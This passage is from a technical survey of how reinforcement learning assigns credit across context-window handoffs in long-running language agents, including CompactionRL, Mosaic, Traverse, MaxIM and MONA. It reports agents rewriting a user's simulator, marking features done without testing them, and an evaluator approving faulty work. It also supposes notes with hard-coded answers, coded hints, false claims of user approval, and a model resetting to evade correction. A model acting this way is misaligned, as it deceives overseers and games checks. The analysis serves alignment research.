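Cassano and Rush also print a summary from a job in which Composer had to build the game Doom to run on a simulator supplied by the user. Composer eventually solved it in 170 turns. In the summary, the agent addresses its list of unfinished work to "the next assistant", although a model with the same weights would do that work and one reward covered both windows. An agent trained with a shared reward can evidently still describe the next window as a different assistant. The agent also reports that it had rewritten part of the user's simulator. The user hadn't forbidden this, but the next window received the change as a finished step, and a good final score would reinforce both the change and the note about it.

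Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions about whole books while holding at most 20,000 tokens in context. The agent can write notes at any time. All its tokens share one advantage across windows. Besides the answer, the score rewards a readable format, well-calibrated confidence and valid notes. Notes are valid if every window before the last contains at least one, the whole attempt contains fewer than five, each follows some new work, and no two are nearly identical. (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the name *MEMENTO* for a different method, which compresses blocks of a model's reasoning.)

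The full system raised accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%. Part of this gain came from fine-tuning on about 6,000 example runs into which another model had later inserted notes. Without this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning made the agent stop using resets almost entirely within 20 training steps. It learned to finish in one window instead and reached 57.5% in a test without retries, where the fine-tuned agent reached 66.3%.

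The formula for the push toward note-writing, p(1 − p) times the difference in credit, helps explain this. Only about 6% of the untrained model's attempts contained valid notes, and at p = 0.06 the push is less than a quarter as strong as at p = 0.5. If the few notes the agent writes are bad, the difference in credit may also be negative. Shared credit rewards an agent equally for writing useful notes and for working in a way that doesn't require them.

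Early in reinforcement learning, even the prepared agent averaged only about 0.15 resets per attempt, so at most 15% of its attempts had a second window to share the final reward. Letting the trained agent continue past its first window at test time added 8.3 points. Much of the total improvement therefore came from better work within one window.

| Method | Writer of the handoff | Does the final score train the handoff? | What the next window receives |
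|---|---|---|---|
| ReSum-GRPO | A separate, fixed model | No | The question and the summary |
| SUPO | The agent | Yes | The initial prompt and the summary |
| Composer | The agent | Yes | The summary, the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries |
| MEMENTO (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent | Yes, with extra points for valid notes | The task, the tool instructions and the saved notes |

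### CompactionRL: credit that fades with distance

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how credit assignment affects summaries. Z.AI has used the method in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so for at least part of that training the rewarded unit was the whole chain of context windows.

Their main experiments use GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with a context budget of 80,000 tokens, and the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash with a budget of 64,000. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the harness prompts the model for a summary under nine headings, including the user's request, the files changed, the errors met and the pending tasks. It then builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. The harness can do this up to three times per job.

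The formula for the rebuilt context does not separately include the user's original message. The summarizing instruction repeats the message, so the model can copy it into the summary. In the library job, the interface rule would reach window 2 only if the model copied it, whereas SUPO would carry the first message over unchanged.

The only reward is for completing the task correctly, and all the windows share it. Li and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately because a hand-written measure might miss the details that the next window needs.

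CompactionRL trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the current context, instead of using GRPO's comparison groups. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it. Later changes in the prediction also count, but their weight is multiplied by γλ for each token of distance, where γ is the discount on future reward and λ controls how much the calculation relies on later changes. At the end of the job, the actual reward replaces the prediction.

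A difficulty arises because training treats each window as a separate example and puts the final reward at the end of each one. The last action of window 1 then looks as close to the result as the last action of the whole job. CompactionRL corrects for this by multiplying all the advantages in a window by

(γλ)^N,

where N is the number of trained tokens that the model writes after that window. If γλ = 0.9999 and N = 20,000, the factor is about 0.135, so the window keeps roughly an eighth of its uncorrected credit. The factor resembles β in the earlier formula, but it depends on how much the agent writes later and not on how many resets come between.

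Li and colleagues set γ = 1 and λ = 1 − 1/(1.5*l*), where *l* is the response length. If *l* counts all the trained tokens in the chain, the factor can't fall below about 0.51, because N can't exceed *l*. If *l* counts only one window's tokens, a window of 10,000 tokens followed by another 20,000 would have a factor of about 0.26. Either way, the final result affects every window.

The correction approximates credit over the whole chain. Suppose the agent finds the cause of a bug in window 1, and the critic's prediction jumps from 0.3 to 0.6. An exact calculation would credit the full jump to the action that caused it, and would add smaller amounts for changes in the critic's prediction during window 2. CompactionRL gives the final reward the right weight, but it also shrinks the jump, multiplying it by (γλ)^N, and leaves out the changes in window 2. Li and colleagues accept this error to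 keep training fast, because an exact calculation would have to work backward from the last window to the first, and the software couldn't process the windows in parallel.

### Results and ablations for GLM-4.5-Air

Li and colleagues tested the agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software projects, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, with the standard deviation over three test runs.

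| Training | Compaction during the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 2.8 |
| Starting model | Yes | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in single windows | No | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 20.2 ± 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning in single windows | Yes | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
| SUPO | Yes | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL without training on summary tokens | Yes | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
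| CompactionRL without the cross-window factor | Yes | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |
| CompactionRL without equal weight per token | Yes | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
| Full CompactionRL | Yes | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

The full method beat the starting model with compaction by 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on the summary tokens accounts for 4.5 points of the gain on Terminal-Bench, but only 1.9 on SWE-bench, or about four tasks, which is within the spread of the test runs. GLM-4.7-Flash shows the same pattern, with gains of 1.5 points on SWE-bench and 7.8 on Terminal-Bench. The evidence for training on summaries therefore comes mostly from Terminal-Bench.

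Removing the cross-window factor lowered scores by 3.4 and 3.7 points. This ablation tests how much weight early windows should get within a chain, and reducing credit with distance seems to help. It doesn't compare a window-sized unit with a chain-sized one, because every window still receives the final reward when the factor is removed.

How credit is spread over tokens mattered more. In the full method, every trained token has equal weight. Without this rule, each stretch of work and each summary counts equally, however long it is. Summaries are much shorter than the work they describe, so each summary token gets far more weight, and an attempt with many compactions counts for more than one with few. The version without this rule did hardly better than the starting model. CompactionRL's lead over SUPO is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in several ways, including the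 use of a critic.

The spreads in the table come from testing the same models repeatedly, so they don't include the chance variation between training runs. Li and colleagues say they repeated the CompactionRL training with two random seeds and found similar performance.

They also trained a version of GLM-4.5-Air without compaction, in one window of 160,000 tokens. When tested in a single window of that size, this long-window model solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the CompactionRL model solved 61.8%. When tested with compaction, the long-window model solved 62.8% and the CompactionRL model solved 66.4%. Some of what the model learned from CompactionRL therefore seems specific to working across handoffs.

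### Changing only the summarizer

A separate test kept the working agent fixed and changed the model that wrote its summaries. The agent, GLM-4.7-Flash without CompactionRL training, solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The last score is close to the 56.0% that the same model reached after full CompactionRL training.

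The test shows that the handoff can limit a whole job, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The summarizer has to provide important decisions and a next step as well as facts, so a stronger one can do some of the agent's thinking. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they replaced Qwen3-30B with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as summarizer, their smallest agent's score on GAIA, a test of general research questions, rose from 27.5% to 40.5%. The score of their largest agent, which presumably needed less help, rose only from 45.6% to 51.5%.

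### Summaries grew when the reward trained them

Li and colleagues tracked the length of GLM-4.5-Air's summaries during training. The summaries became longer and more detailed when the update included the summary tokens, and shorter when it left them out. In both versions the agent worked through compactions and its other actions received the final reward, so the difference was whether the summaries got credit. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that credit assignment changes what one window passes to the next.

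In the version that didn't train summaries, the summaries shrank even though their tokens were left out of the update, so training didn't act on them directly. The agent's reasoning in each turn also became shorter, and this brevity may have carried over to the summaries because the same weights write both.

The same caution applies to the growth. With summary training, the model also wrote more reasoning per turn, so it may simply have become wordier. Other results suggest that the extra detail was useful. The full version solved more tasks, made fewer tool calls and compacted less often than the version with untrained summaries, which would make sense if the agent had less to rediscover after each reset. Comparing summaries of equal length would separate useful detail from wordiness.

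A shared reward doesn't always favour long summaries. Composer's trained summaries are about a fifth as long as those of Cursor's baseline. This comparison is between two methods, while Li and colleagues followed one model over time, so the results don't conflict. The instructions also differ. CompactionRL asks for nine headings and exact commands, while Composer gets a single short request.

### Were the trained summaries accurate?

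Longer summaries could contain more errors. In an appendix, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 task samples on a scale from 0 to 5. It graded each one three times, with the surrounding run for reference.

| What the judge graded | Trained in single windows | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
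| Failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Overall | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The overall difference of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so it is probably real but could be very small. The share of scores from 0 to 2 fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. Scores for requirements improved most, which is encouraging for cases like the interface rule. On tasks where both models compacted, CompactionRL succeeded on 38.10% and the other model on 28.57%. These percentages match 8 and 6 successes out of 21, so the difference may be only two tasks.

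The weaker model in this comparison had never trained with compaction, so the appendix doesn't show whether the summaries became more accurate because they received credit or whether practice with compacted histories was enough. Grading the version with untrained summaries would have answered that.

Li and colleagues found three recurring faults in the poorer summaries. Some gave the wrong cause for a failed test. Some presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution. Others called the work complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. The last fault would probably appear in the library job if the agent renamed a public function and all 40 checks passed, because the score doesn't cover the rule the agent broke.

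### A more direct score for the summary

A shared final reward is a poor measure of any single summary, because a good summary is penalized if a later window fails and a poor one is rewarded if a later window recovers. *Traverse* (2026) objects more broadly that sharing the reward reinforces many actions that are only weakly connected to the result.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the shared reward but adds a second signal. After each compaction, the method compares the probabilities the model gives its next words when it reads the summary with those it would give if it read the full history. The closer the two sets are, the more credit the summary gets. The signal also trains the agent to act more like it would have with the full history.

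With Qwen3.5-4B and windows of 32,000 tokens, the addition raised accuracy by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on the task reward alone. The added signal favours summaries that keep the agent on its previous course, even where the shared reward would favour a change that helps the job succeed. If the library agent was about to break the interface rule, a summary would earn more of this credit for preserving that plan than for correcting it.

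### After the chain ends

These experiments show that the rewarded goal covers the whole chain of windows, but they don't show which goal the agent pursues. An agent could write a good summary because it aims to produce working software, or just because it has a habit of filling in headings thoroughly.

Lu and colleagues provide limited evidence of how far the learned behavior extends. On BrowseComp-Plus, they allowed the trained agent more summaries at test time than it could use in training, and accuracy rose by up to 7.0%. The agent evidently hadn't learned that useful work stops after three windows. This would fit either a goal that lasts until the question is answered or a habit of continuing to search after each summary.

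Accuracy on these benchmarks can't show whether the agent cares about anything after the chain, because the agent never has a chance to give up some of its score for a later benefit. The library job would test this if the agent could spend part of its last window on the conversion tool for next year's upgrade, passing fewer checks as a result, and if no reward in training had ever depended on such a tool.

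## Training experiments that divide or cut the reward between windows

Giving every window the same final reward makes the chain the rewarded unit, but a window that found the answer then earns no more than one that made no useful progress. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mosaic* that a shared reward also gives no guidance on how many windows a job should use. The reward signal becomes less precise as the chain gets longer. Several groups have therefore tried dividing the reward between windows or withholding it from some of them.

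### Fewer windows after success, more after failure

Mosaic keeps the final score and adjusts it for the length of the chain. It measures length in sessions, which are slightly smaller than windows because writing a summary counts as a separate session. A run with one compaction therefore has three sessions.

The agent attempts each question eight times. Mosaic separates the successful attempts from the failed ones and ranks each set by number of sessions, from *u* = −1 for the fewest to *u* = +1 for the most. It then multiplies each attempt's advantage by 1 − 0.2*u*. In the earlier example, the library agent succeeded in two of eight attempts, so each success had an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. After the adjustment, the shorter success gets +2.08 and the longer one +1.39. The failures range from −0.69 for the shortest to −0.46 for the longest.

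When all eight attempts have the same result, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. Mosaic then scores the attempts by their session counts instead. If all eight succeed, the shortest attempt gets +0.2 and the longest −0.2, so training discourages some attempts that got the right answer. If all eight fail, the shortest gets −0.1 and the longest gets 0.

The reasoning is that a long success used more sessions than it needed, while in a short failure the agent may have given up too soon. But the agent can't simply follow this rule, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't know during a run whether it will succeed. What it can learn depends on the mix of successes and failures. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so the successes in a mixed group carry as much total weight as the failures. If session counts vary about equally in both sets, the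 pushes toward shorter and longer runs cancel out overall. The adjustment can still reinforce habits tied to what the agent sees, such as stopping when the evidence resembles that in successful runs. It favors shorter runs on questions the agent always solves and longer runs on questions it always fails.

The number of sessions is only a rough measure of effort. The harness compacts the context when it nears its limit, so a failing agent could reduce its penalty by reading long, irrelevant pages until it triggers another compaction. Conversely, in the library job, an agent that used a third window to confirm it had kept the interface rule would earn less than one that stopped after two, because none of the 40 checks covers the rule.

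### A score for what each session adds

Mosaic also gives each session its own score, which is the increase, from the start of the session to its end, in the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer's tokens. To measure this after a run ends, the software takes the context from each of those two points and appends a sentence stating that there is enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer.

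Suppose a window of searching raises the typical probability of an answer token from 10% to 40%. Its score is ln(0.4/0.1), about +1.39. The summary then loses a detail, and the probability falls to 30%, for a score of −0.29. Summaries usually gain less than searches, so Mosaic compares them only with other summaries for the same question. A summary that loses a little can still get a positive result if the others lost more. Mosaic counts the result at a tenth of its value and drops it if it would change the advantage's sign. The last session gets no score of this kind, because its context already contains the agent's answer.

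This part of the credit stops at the session's end, like the formula at β = 0. A note listing dead ends could save the next window a lot of searching but barely raise the probability of the correct answer at the reset, so only the shared final score can reward it. If each session were also credited with later increases, its local score would add up to the total change from its start to the end of the run, and would also reflect the whole chain.

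The method also needs a correct answer short enough to append, such as the answer to a web-search question. A converted library can take many correct forms, so that job would need a substitute, such as a forecast of how many checks will pass.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,000 search questions. They tested it on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which require persistent web searching.

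| Training | Accuracy with compaction | Average sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.80% | 1.70 |
| GRPO in single windows | 34.68% | 1.24 |
| Broadcasting | 35.31% | 3.17 |
| Mosaic | 38.86% | 2.35 |

If these averages count summaries as sessions, broadcasting used about 1.1 compactions per question and Mosaic about 0.7. Broadcasting beat ordinary single-window training by 0.63 points, or about eight questions, despite using far more sessions. Mosaic beat broadcasting by about 45 questions. Each of Mosaic's two parts alone also beat broadcasting, and the two together did better still. The experiment covers one small model and one benchmark, but it suggests that how the reward is divided can matter more than whether the windows share it.

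The share of sessions that made the correct answer more likely rose from 37% before training to 48% with broadcasting and 60% with Mosaic. Mosaic's higher figure is partly expected because it trains directly on that quantity. The increase with broadcasting is more informative because it came from a plain shared reward, which still made individual sessions more useful.

*Self-Credit* has the agent cite, in each handoff summary, the earlier turns that held critical evidence. If the attempt succeeds, those turns get a larger advantage. As the paper warns, this gives the agent a reason to cite everything, so the method compares attempts at the same question. A turn gets the most credit if at least two successful attempts cite a similar one and no failed attempt does. If successful and failed attempts both cite it, the turn gets no bonus. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat its strongest competitors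 by 8.5 points with one model size and 5.6 with another, although the test set has only 83 questions. Summaries in successful attempts always receive the bonus, so the comparison checks which turns a summary cites but not whether the summary is accurate.

### Training only the last window

Traverse applies the reward only to the last window. Its agent, built on a 35-billion-parameter model, decides when to reset. To do so, it calls a tool that saves a structured note, and the next window starts from the question and the note.

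The last window is closest to the result, so its signal is the least noisy, while a shared reward also reinforces earlier actions that had little to do with the outcome. *Traverse* compares crediting only the last window with two forms of shared credit. One weights every window equally, which gives runs with more windows more influence, and the other weights every run equally. The table gives scores on 185 BrowseComp questions and on WideSearch, where agents collect many facts into a table. The fine-tuning score on WideSearch is calculated from the reported gain of 7.9 points.

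| Training | BrowseComp subset | WideSearch, items |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Shared reward, equal weight per window | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| Shared reward, equal weight per run | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Reward for the last window only | 65.2 | 71.1 |

With equal weight per window, the agent reset later and later until it almost stopped resetting, and more runs ended because they ran out of context. With equal weight per run, it eventually reset too often and too early, and repeated the same searches. Sharing the reward didn't always hurt, since equal weight per window did better on WideSearch than fine-tuning.

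These failures seem to conflict with the success of SUPO and CompactionRL, which also share the final reward. One likely reason is that their harnesses compact at a set length, so the agent can't learn to stop compacting. In Traverse, the shared reward also trains the agent's decision to reset.

### What shapes the earlier notes in Traverse

The agent learns much of its note-writing from the fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning. The developers collected runs from a stronger model and excluded turns with obvious faults, such as resetting too early or after finding the answer. The tool's form also guides the agent with fields for verified and conflicting facts, dead ends and unexplored leads, and it requires a progress report and a first step for the next window.

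Reinforcement learning can still affect *when* the agent resets. A window that ends in a wrong answer or runs out of space is by definition the last one, so training discourages what happened in it. Runs that did reset also have an influence, because their results raise or lower the group average. Suppose at some point the agent answers immediately half the time and is right in 30% of those cases, while the other half of the time it resets first and is right in 50%. The average is 40%, so immediate answers score below it and become less likely, even though training never updates on the decision to reset.

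Let *p* be the probability of answering immediately, q_A the success rate when it does, and q_R the success rate when it resets first. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected push toward answering immediately is

p(1 − p)² (q_A − q_R).

If all the windows shared the reward, it would be p(1 − p)(q_A − q_R). Training only the last window therefore pushes this choice in the same direction, but more weakly.

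Training does not directly reinforce the content of the note. One library agent might include the interface rule in its note while another leaves it out, but both windows end in a reset, so the model isn't trained on either note. If the better note leads to success, training reinforces what the agent did after reading it. The notes can change only as a side effect of other updates, because the same weights produce all of the agent's text. This side effect could still matter, since Li and colleagues saw summaries shrink when training left them out.

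Traverse's notes seem to have remained useful. In one published example, the agent searched a team's current roster for a Japanese baseball player. It saved a note that this approach had failed and that the player might have left, then found him among the team's former players. Reinforcement learning added 4.8 points on the BrowseComp subset, though it didn't directly reward a note that led to a new window. Comparing notes from before and after this training would show whether their quality changed or only the agent's use of them.

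Because the update excludes everything the agent does before a reset, the agent's choice of when to reset determines which of its actions training can reinforce or discourage. There is no evidence that the agent exploited this, but a model that understood the rule could protect its behavior in a window from correction by ending the window with a reset.

### FoldAct's bonus for a used summary

A developer can also score the handoff separately. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao et al., 2025) argues that summaries need a separate score because they determine what the agent will see later. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they receive only about 10% of the training signal, although one bad summary can spoil all the work that follows.

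FoldAct calculates one loss for summaries and another for all other actions. A summary gets +0.2 if the task succeeds and the agent used the summary, and −0.2 if the agent wrote it before having any information to summarize. FoldAct changes how strongly training acts on the summary, but this reward remains tied to the whole chain because the bonus still depends on the final result.

The bonus doesn't depend on what the summary contributed. If the library agent leaves a note listing answers to hard-code and the next window uses it to pass the checks, the note earns +0.2. A vague note also earns it if the next window succeeds by rereading the files. The penalty applies only to summaries invented when there was nothing to summarize, not to false statements mixed in with real findings.

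Like RECAP, FoldAct trains the agent to behave after compaction much as it would with the full history, using an additional loss. Without this loss, the 7-billion-parameter search agent began producing long, repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, training stayed stable, and exact-match accuracy was 29.5% instead of 26.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The loss made almost no difference on PopQA, which asks about less famous subjects. These comparisons don't isolate the summary bonus, so they can't show whether giving +0.2 for a used summary produces better summaries.

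RECAP's own signal covers only the next window, because Jiang and colleagues stop the comparison at the next compaction. If a summary omits a fact that isn't needed until two windows later, the signal won't detect the loss.

### MaxIM: predicting the answer and staying grounded

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that only writes summaries, which a second model with fixed weights uses. In the main test, the summarizer reads a scientific paper in pieces of 500 tokens. After each piece, it rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens, then loses access to the text. At the end, the second model answers five multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and declining to answer earns 0.

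The summarizer also receives two scores along the way, both from a separate critic model. The *prediction* score measures how much the summary raises the probability of the correct answers. The critic can see these answers during training, but the summarizer can't. The *grounding* score measures how much more likely the summary's words become given the previous summary and the new piece of text. A sentence that neither supports is no more likely with them than without them, so it adds nothing to the score or lowers it.

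The second score is needed because the first has a weakness, which Jeong and colleagues state as a lemma. Many different summaries can predict the same answer equally well, so a summary could contain enough real information to indicate the answer and fill the rest with invented evidence. In the library job, suppose the target is that all 40 checks will pass. A note stating "every conversion tested and confirmed" might predict this very well, even if the agent had tested nothing.

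The grounding score measures whether the source makes each word of the summary more likely. Testing whether someone could reconstruct the source from the summary wouldn't help much, because adding an invented sentence to several true ones doesn't make the source harder to reconstruct.

Jeong and colleagues removed parts of the reward to test their effects. The last two columns come from their second experiment, in which the summarizer keeps track of a simulated user's goals and preferences during a chat. Another model judged which claims in the final summary contradicted the source, and rated user satisfaction from 1 to 10. The satisfaction figures are changes relative to an assistant with no summary.

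| Reward used in training | Score on paper questions | Contradicted claims in chats | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 54.44 | 7.04% | −0.30 |
| Task and prediction | 51.54 | 6.48% | −0.18 |
| Prediction and grounding | 50.30 | 10.53% | 0.00 |
| All three | 66.39 | 4.27% | +0.05 |

Adding the prediction score to the task reward lowered the score on the paper questions, and only combining the task reward with both the prediction and grounding scores clearly raised it. The results don't show the fabrication that the lemma describes, because no version was trained on prediction alone and adding prediction to the task reward didn't increase contradictions. Surprisingly, the version with the grounding score but no task reward had the most contradictions. Grounding seems to have helped only when combined with the task reward.

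The chat experiment gives the best evidence that summaries can score well without helping the assistant that uses them. Its task reward measured the accuracy of the *final* summary about the user. The version trained on that reward alone scored 8.79 out of 10, close to the full method's 9.00. Yet an assistant using its summaries satisfied users less than one with no summaries. Jeong and colleagues explain that a score given only at the end allows errors in earlier summaries, which the assistant relies on when it replies. Even the full method improved user satisfaction by only 0.05 points over no summaries.

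The extra scores worked best when they were temporary. The agent scored 66.39 on the paper questions when the developers phased them out around the middle of training and left only the task reward, compared with 57.10 when they stayed at full strength throughout. This pattern is expected if a summary score is an imperfect substitute for doing the job well, because it would guide the agent usefully at first but lead it away from the task later.

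### Separate attempts with a common reward

In the methods so far, the windows continue one job. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) instead trains agents across several attempts, called episodes. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a system to adapt through its own trial and error. After an attempt, the agent writes a reflection on the feedback and uses it in the next attempt. Its weights do not change at test time.

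The training method, LaMer, optimizes reward across attempts to encourage exploration. The same formula applies, with attempts in place of windows. Suppose an agent that goes straight for a solution has a 30% chance of success on each of two attempts, while one that spends the first attempt exploring has a 10% chance on the first and 60% on the second. Exploring lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points on the first attempt and raises it by 30 on the second, so training favors it when β is above 2/3. If each attempt were credited only with its own reward, training would discourage exploring on the first attempt, even though it makes the second more likely to succeed.

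LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in Webshop (a simulated online store). It also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. The gains are the combined effect of the training across attempts and the written reflections.

Each attempt is an intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode also includes the later attempts. A new game starts with a fresh board, unlike a new window in the library job. Training still connects the attempts, because success in the second adds to the reward for what the agent did in the first. So whether the world resets between two stretches of work doesn't determine whether they are one episode for training.

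### Replacing the next window's result with approval

Crediting one window for results in later windows is risky because training can reinforce any plan that spans two windows, including one that no person would accept. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to train an agent to plan ahead without that credit.

The method has two parts. Myopic optimization credits each step only with its own reward, which corresponds to β = 0. Non-myopic approval adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The credit for a step is therefore

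immediate reward + approval,

with nothing from later steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as preparation. It has no reason to learn an opaque strategy, because the strategy earns no extra approval and probably costs something to carry out.

A developer could apply MONA at a context reset. The update for window 1 would depend on the checks passed in that window and a reviewer's approval of the note, but not on the result of window 2. None of the training experiments described here does this, so its effects are untested. FoldAct, MaxIM and RECAP also score summaries, but they train on the task's outcome too, which MONA would exclude.

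With the earlier numbers for the library job, and a reviewer who expresses approval as the expected number of extra checks, the credit to window 1 might look like this:

| What window 1 leaves | Checks in windows 1 and 2 | Shared credit | Approval | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 12 and 8 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| A useful note that the reviewer understands | 10 and 14 | 24 | 6 | 16 |
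| A useful note that the reviewer undervalues | 10 and 14 | 24 | 1 | 11 |
| Answers to hard-code | 10 and 14 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| A false claim that the reviewer believes | 10 and 14 | 24 | 6 | 16 |

If the reviewer judges well, MONA keeps the full incentive to write an honest note, which is worth 4 more than no note under either system. It also removes the incentive to pass on answers for the next window to hard-code, since the reviewer can see what such a note is for. A coded hint that only the next window would understand would earn no approval either.

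The third row shows the loss in performance. A note may be valuable for reasons the reviewer can't see, perhaps because it records an odd constraint that nobody would expect to matter. Training would then discourage the agent from writing such notes, and later success could not correct the mistake. The reviewer's ability to predict what will be useful would therefore limit how well the agent prepares for later windows.

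MaxIM gives an indirect indication of how large that disadvantage can be. In one baseline, the developers sampled eight versions of each summary, kept the one with the best immediate score from the critic and trained the summarizer to imitate those choices. This baseline scored 29.05 on the paper questions, slightly below the 31.30 of a model with no training. Choosing the best-scoring summary at every step produced a poor chain of summaries, though the critic used a fixed formula and an informed human reviewer might judge them much better.

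MONA does not prevent the false claim in the last row. A note falsely stating that the user approved a change to the public interface would earn full credit if the reviewer believed it. The paper calls this single-step reward hacking and considers it easier to address than a plan spread over many steps. To address it at a reset, the reviewer would need the user's original messages and the current files along with the note. The reviewer could not check an encrypted or numerical handoff unless it was also available in a readable form.

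The developer would also have to decide what counts as a step. If a step is a whole window, the agent can still learn plans that raise its reward within that window, which can contain hundreds of actions. Reviewing each action separately would prevent that but require far more reviewing. The separation would also weaken if the developer trained the reviewer on which notes had led to success. Window 2's results would then influence the approval of later notes, and if a note worked for a bad reason, the reviewer could learn to approve others like it.

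## What deployed systems hand over, and what goal it gives the next window

In deployment, where the weights stay fixed, a handoff affects the next context window mainly through the goal it states. Developers have published several designs for long jobs, which differ in who writes the goal, whether the user's limits are included, and whether a person can read the handoff.

### Anthropic's initializer and coding agents

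Anthropic's November 2025 engineering post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that, even with compaction, Opus 4.5 tended to fail in two ways when given only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later, a new session would see how much already worked and declare the job done.

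Anthropic's remedy was to give the first window its own prompt. In that window, an *initializer* agent writes a startup script, a progress log and a list of features, then saves a first version in Git, which records changes to a project's files. In each later window, a *coding agent* reads the log and the Git history, makes some progress and leaves an update.

For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features. One entry reads "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five steps for testing it and the field "passes": false. Every entry starts as failing, which makes it harder for a later session to mistake a half-built application for a finished one.

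A coding agent's prompt gives it two goals: to get more of the listed features working, and to leave the code in a state where another developer could start a new feature without first cleaning it up. Training with window-only credit doesn't reward the second goal, so whether the agent pursues it depends on how well it follows instructions.

In this example, a model expanded the user's one-sentence request into a list of 200 features. In later windows, the agent therefore works mostly toward one session's interpretation of the request. The user can open the list and object to an entry, but checking the whole list means reading all 200.

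The agents that work through the list can also edit it. AI Engineer (2026), a conference's page for a talk on the harness, says the team stored the list as JSON, a format of named fields, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown, which is lightly formatted text. The page adds that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The prompt therefore also forbids them, stating that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025). Neither measure stops an agent from marking an item "passed" too soon. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, an outside digest of Anthropic's post, notes that agents often marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

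In March 2026, Anthropic described a successor with three roles. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through it as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the generator and evaluator agree in a file on what will count as done. When the system built a video game maker, the agreement for its level editor had 27 criteria.

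The evaluator was there because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In early runs it found real faults but rationalized them and approved the work anyway, and its prompt had to be corrected several times. It later caught a recording button in a music program that switched on and off without capturing any sound, which an agent that only looked at the screen could easily have marked as passed.

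The full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent on the game maker, but it produced a game that worked. The characters in the single agent's game didn't respond to input.

The successor also separated the unit of work from the window. With Opus 4.5, the agents worked feature by feature but ran as one continuous session, and automatic compaction shortened the history whenever it grew too long. A window could therefore end partway through a feature, but the agreement about that feature stayed in its file. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator then worked toward the whole specification for over two hours, with no smaller unit defined for it.

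### Compaction from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic offers compaction at a threshold or on demand, and recommends the on-demand version wherever it is available. The agent can keep working while the server writes the summary.

Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a January 2026 beta of the threshold version and includes the default prompt. The prompt instructs the model to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention the user's limits. After compaction, the server drops every message before the summary, so the interface rule reaches window 2 only if the summary includes it. The newer on-demand version may use a different prompt.

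A developer can supply another prompt, but it replaces the default completely. The documentation's example is "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." A developer who copied it would lose the default's request for next steps and still have no request for the user's limits.

A safer way to keep the rule is to use the threshold version's option to pause after it writes the summary, so that the developer's program can put back chosen messages, including instructions. Keeping only the recent turns word for word wouldn't help the library job, because its rule is in the oldest message.

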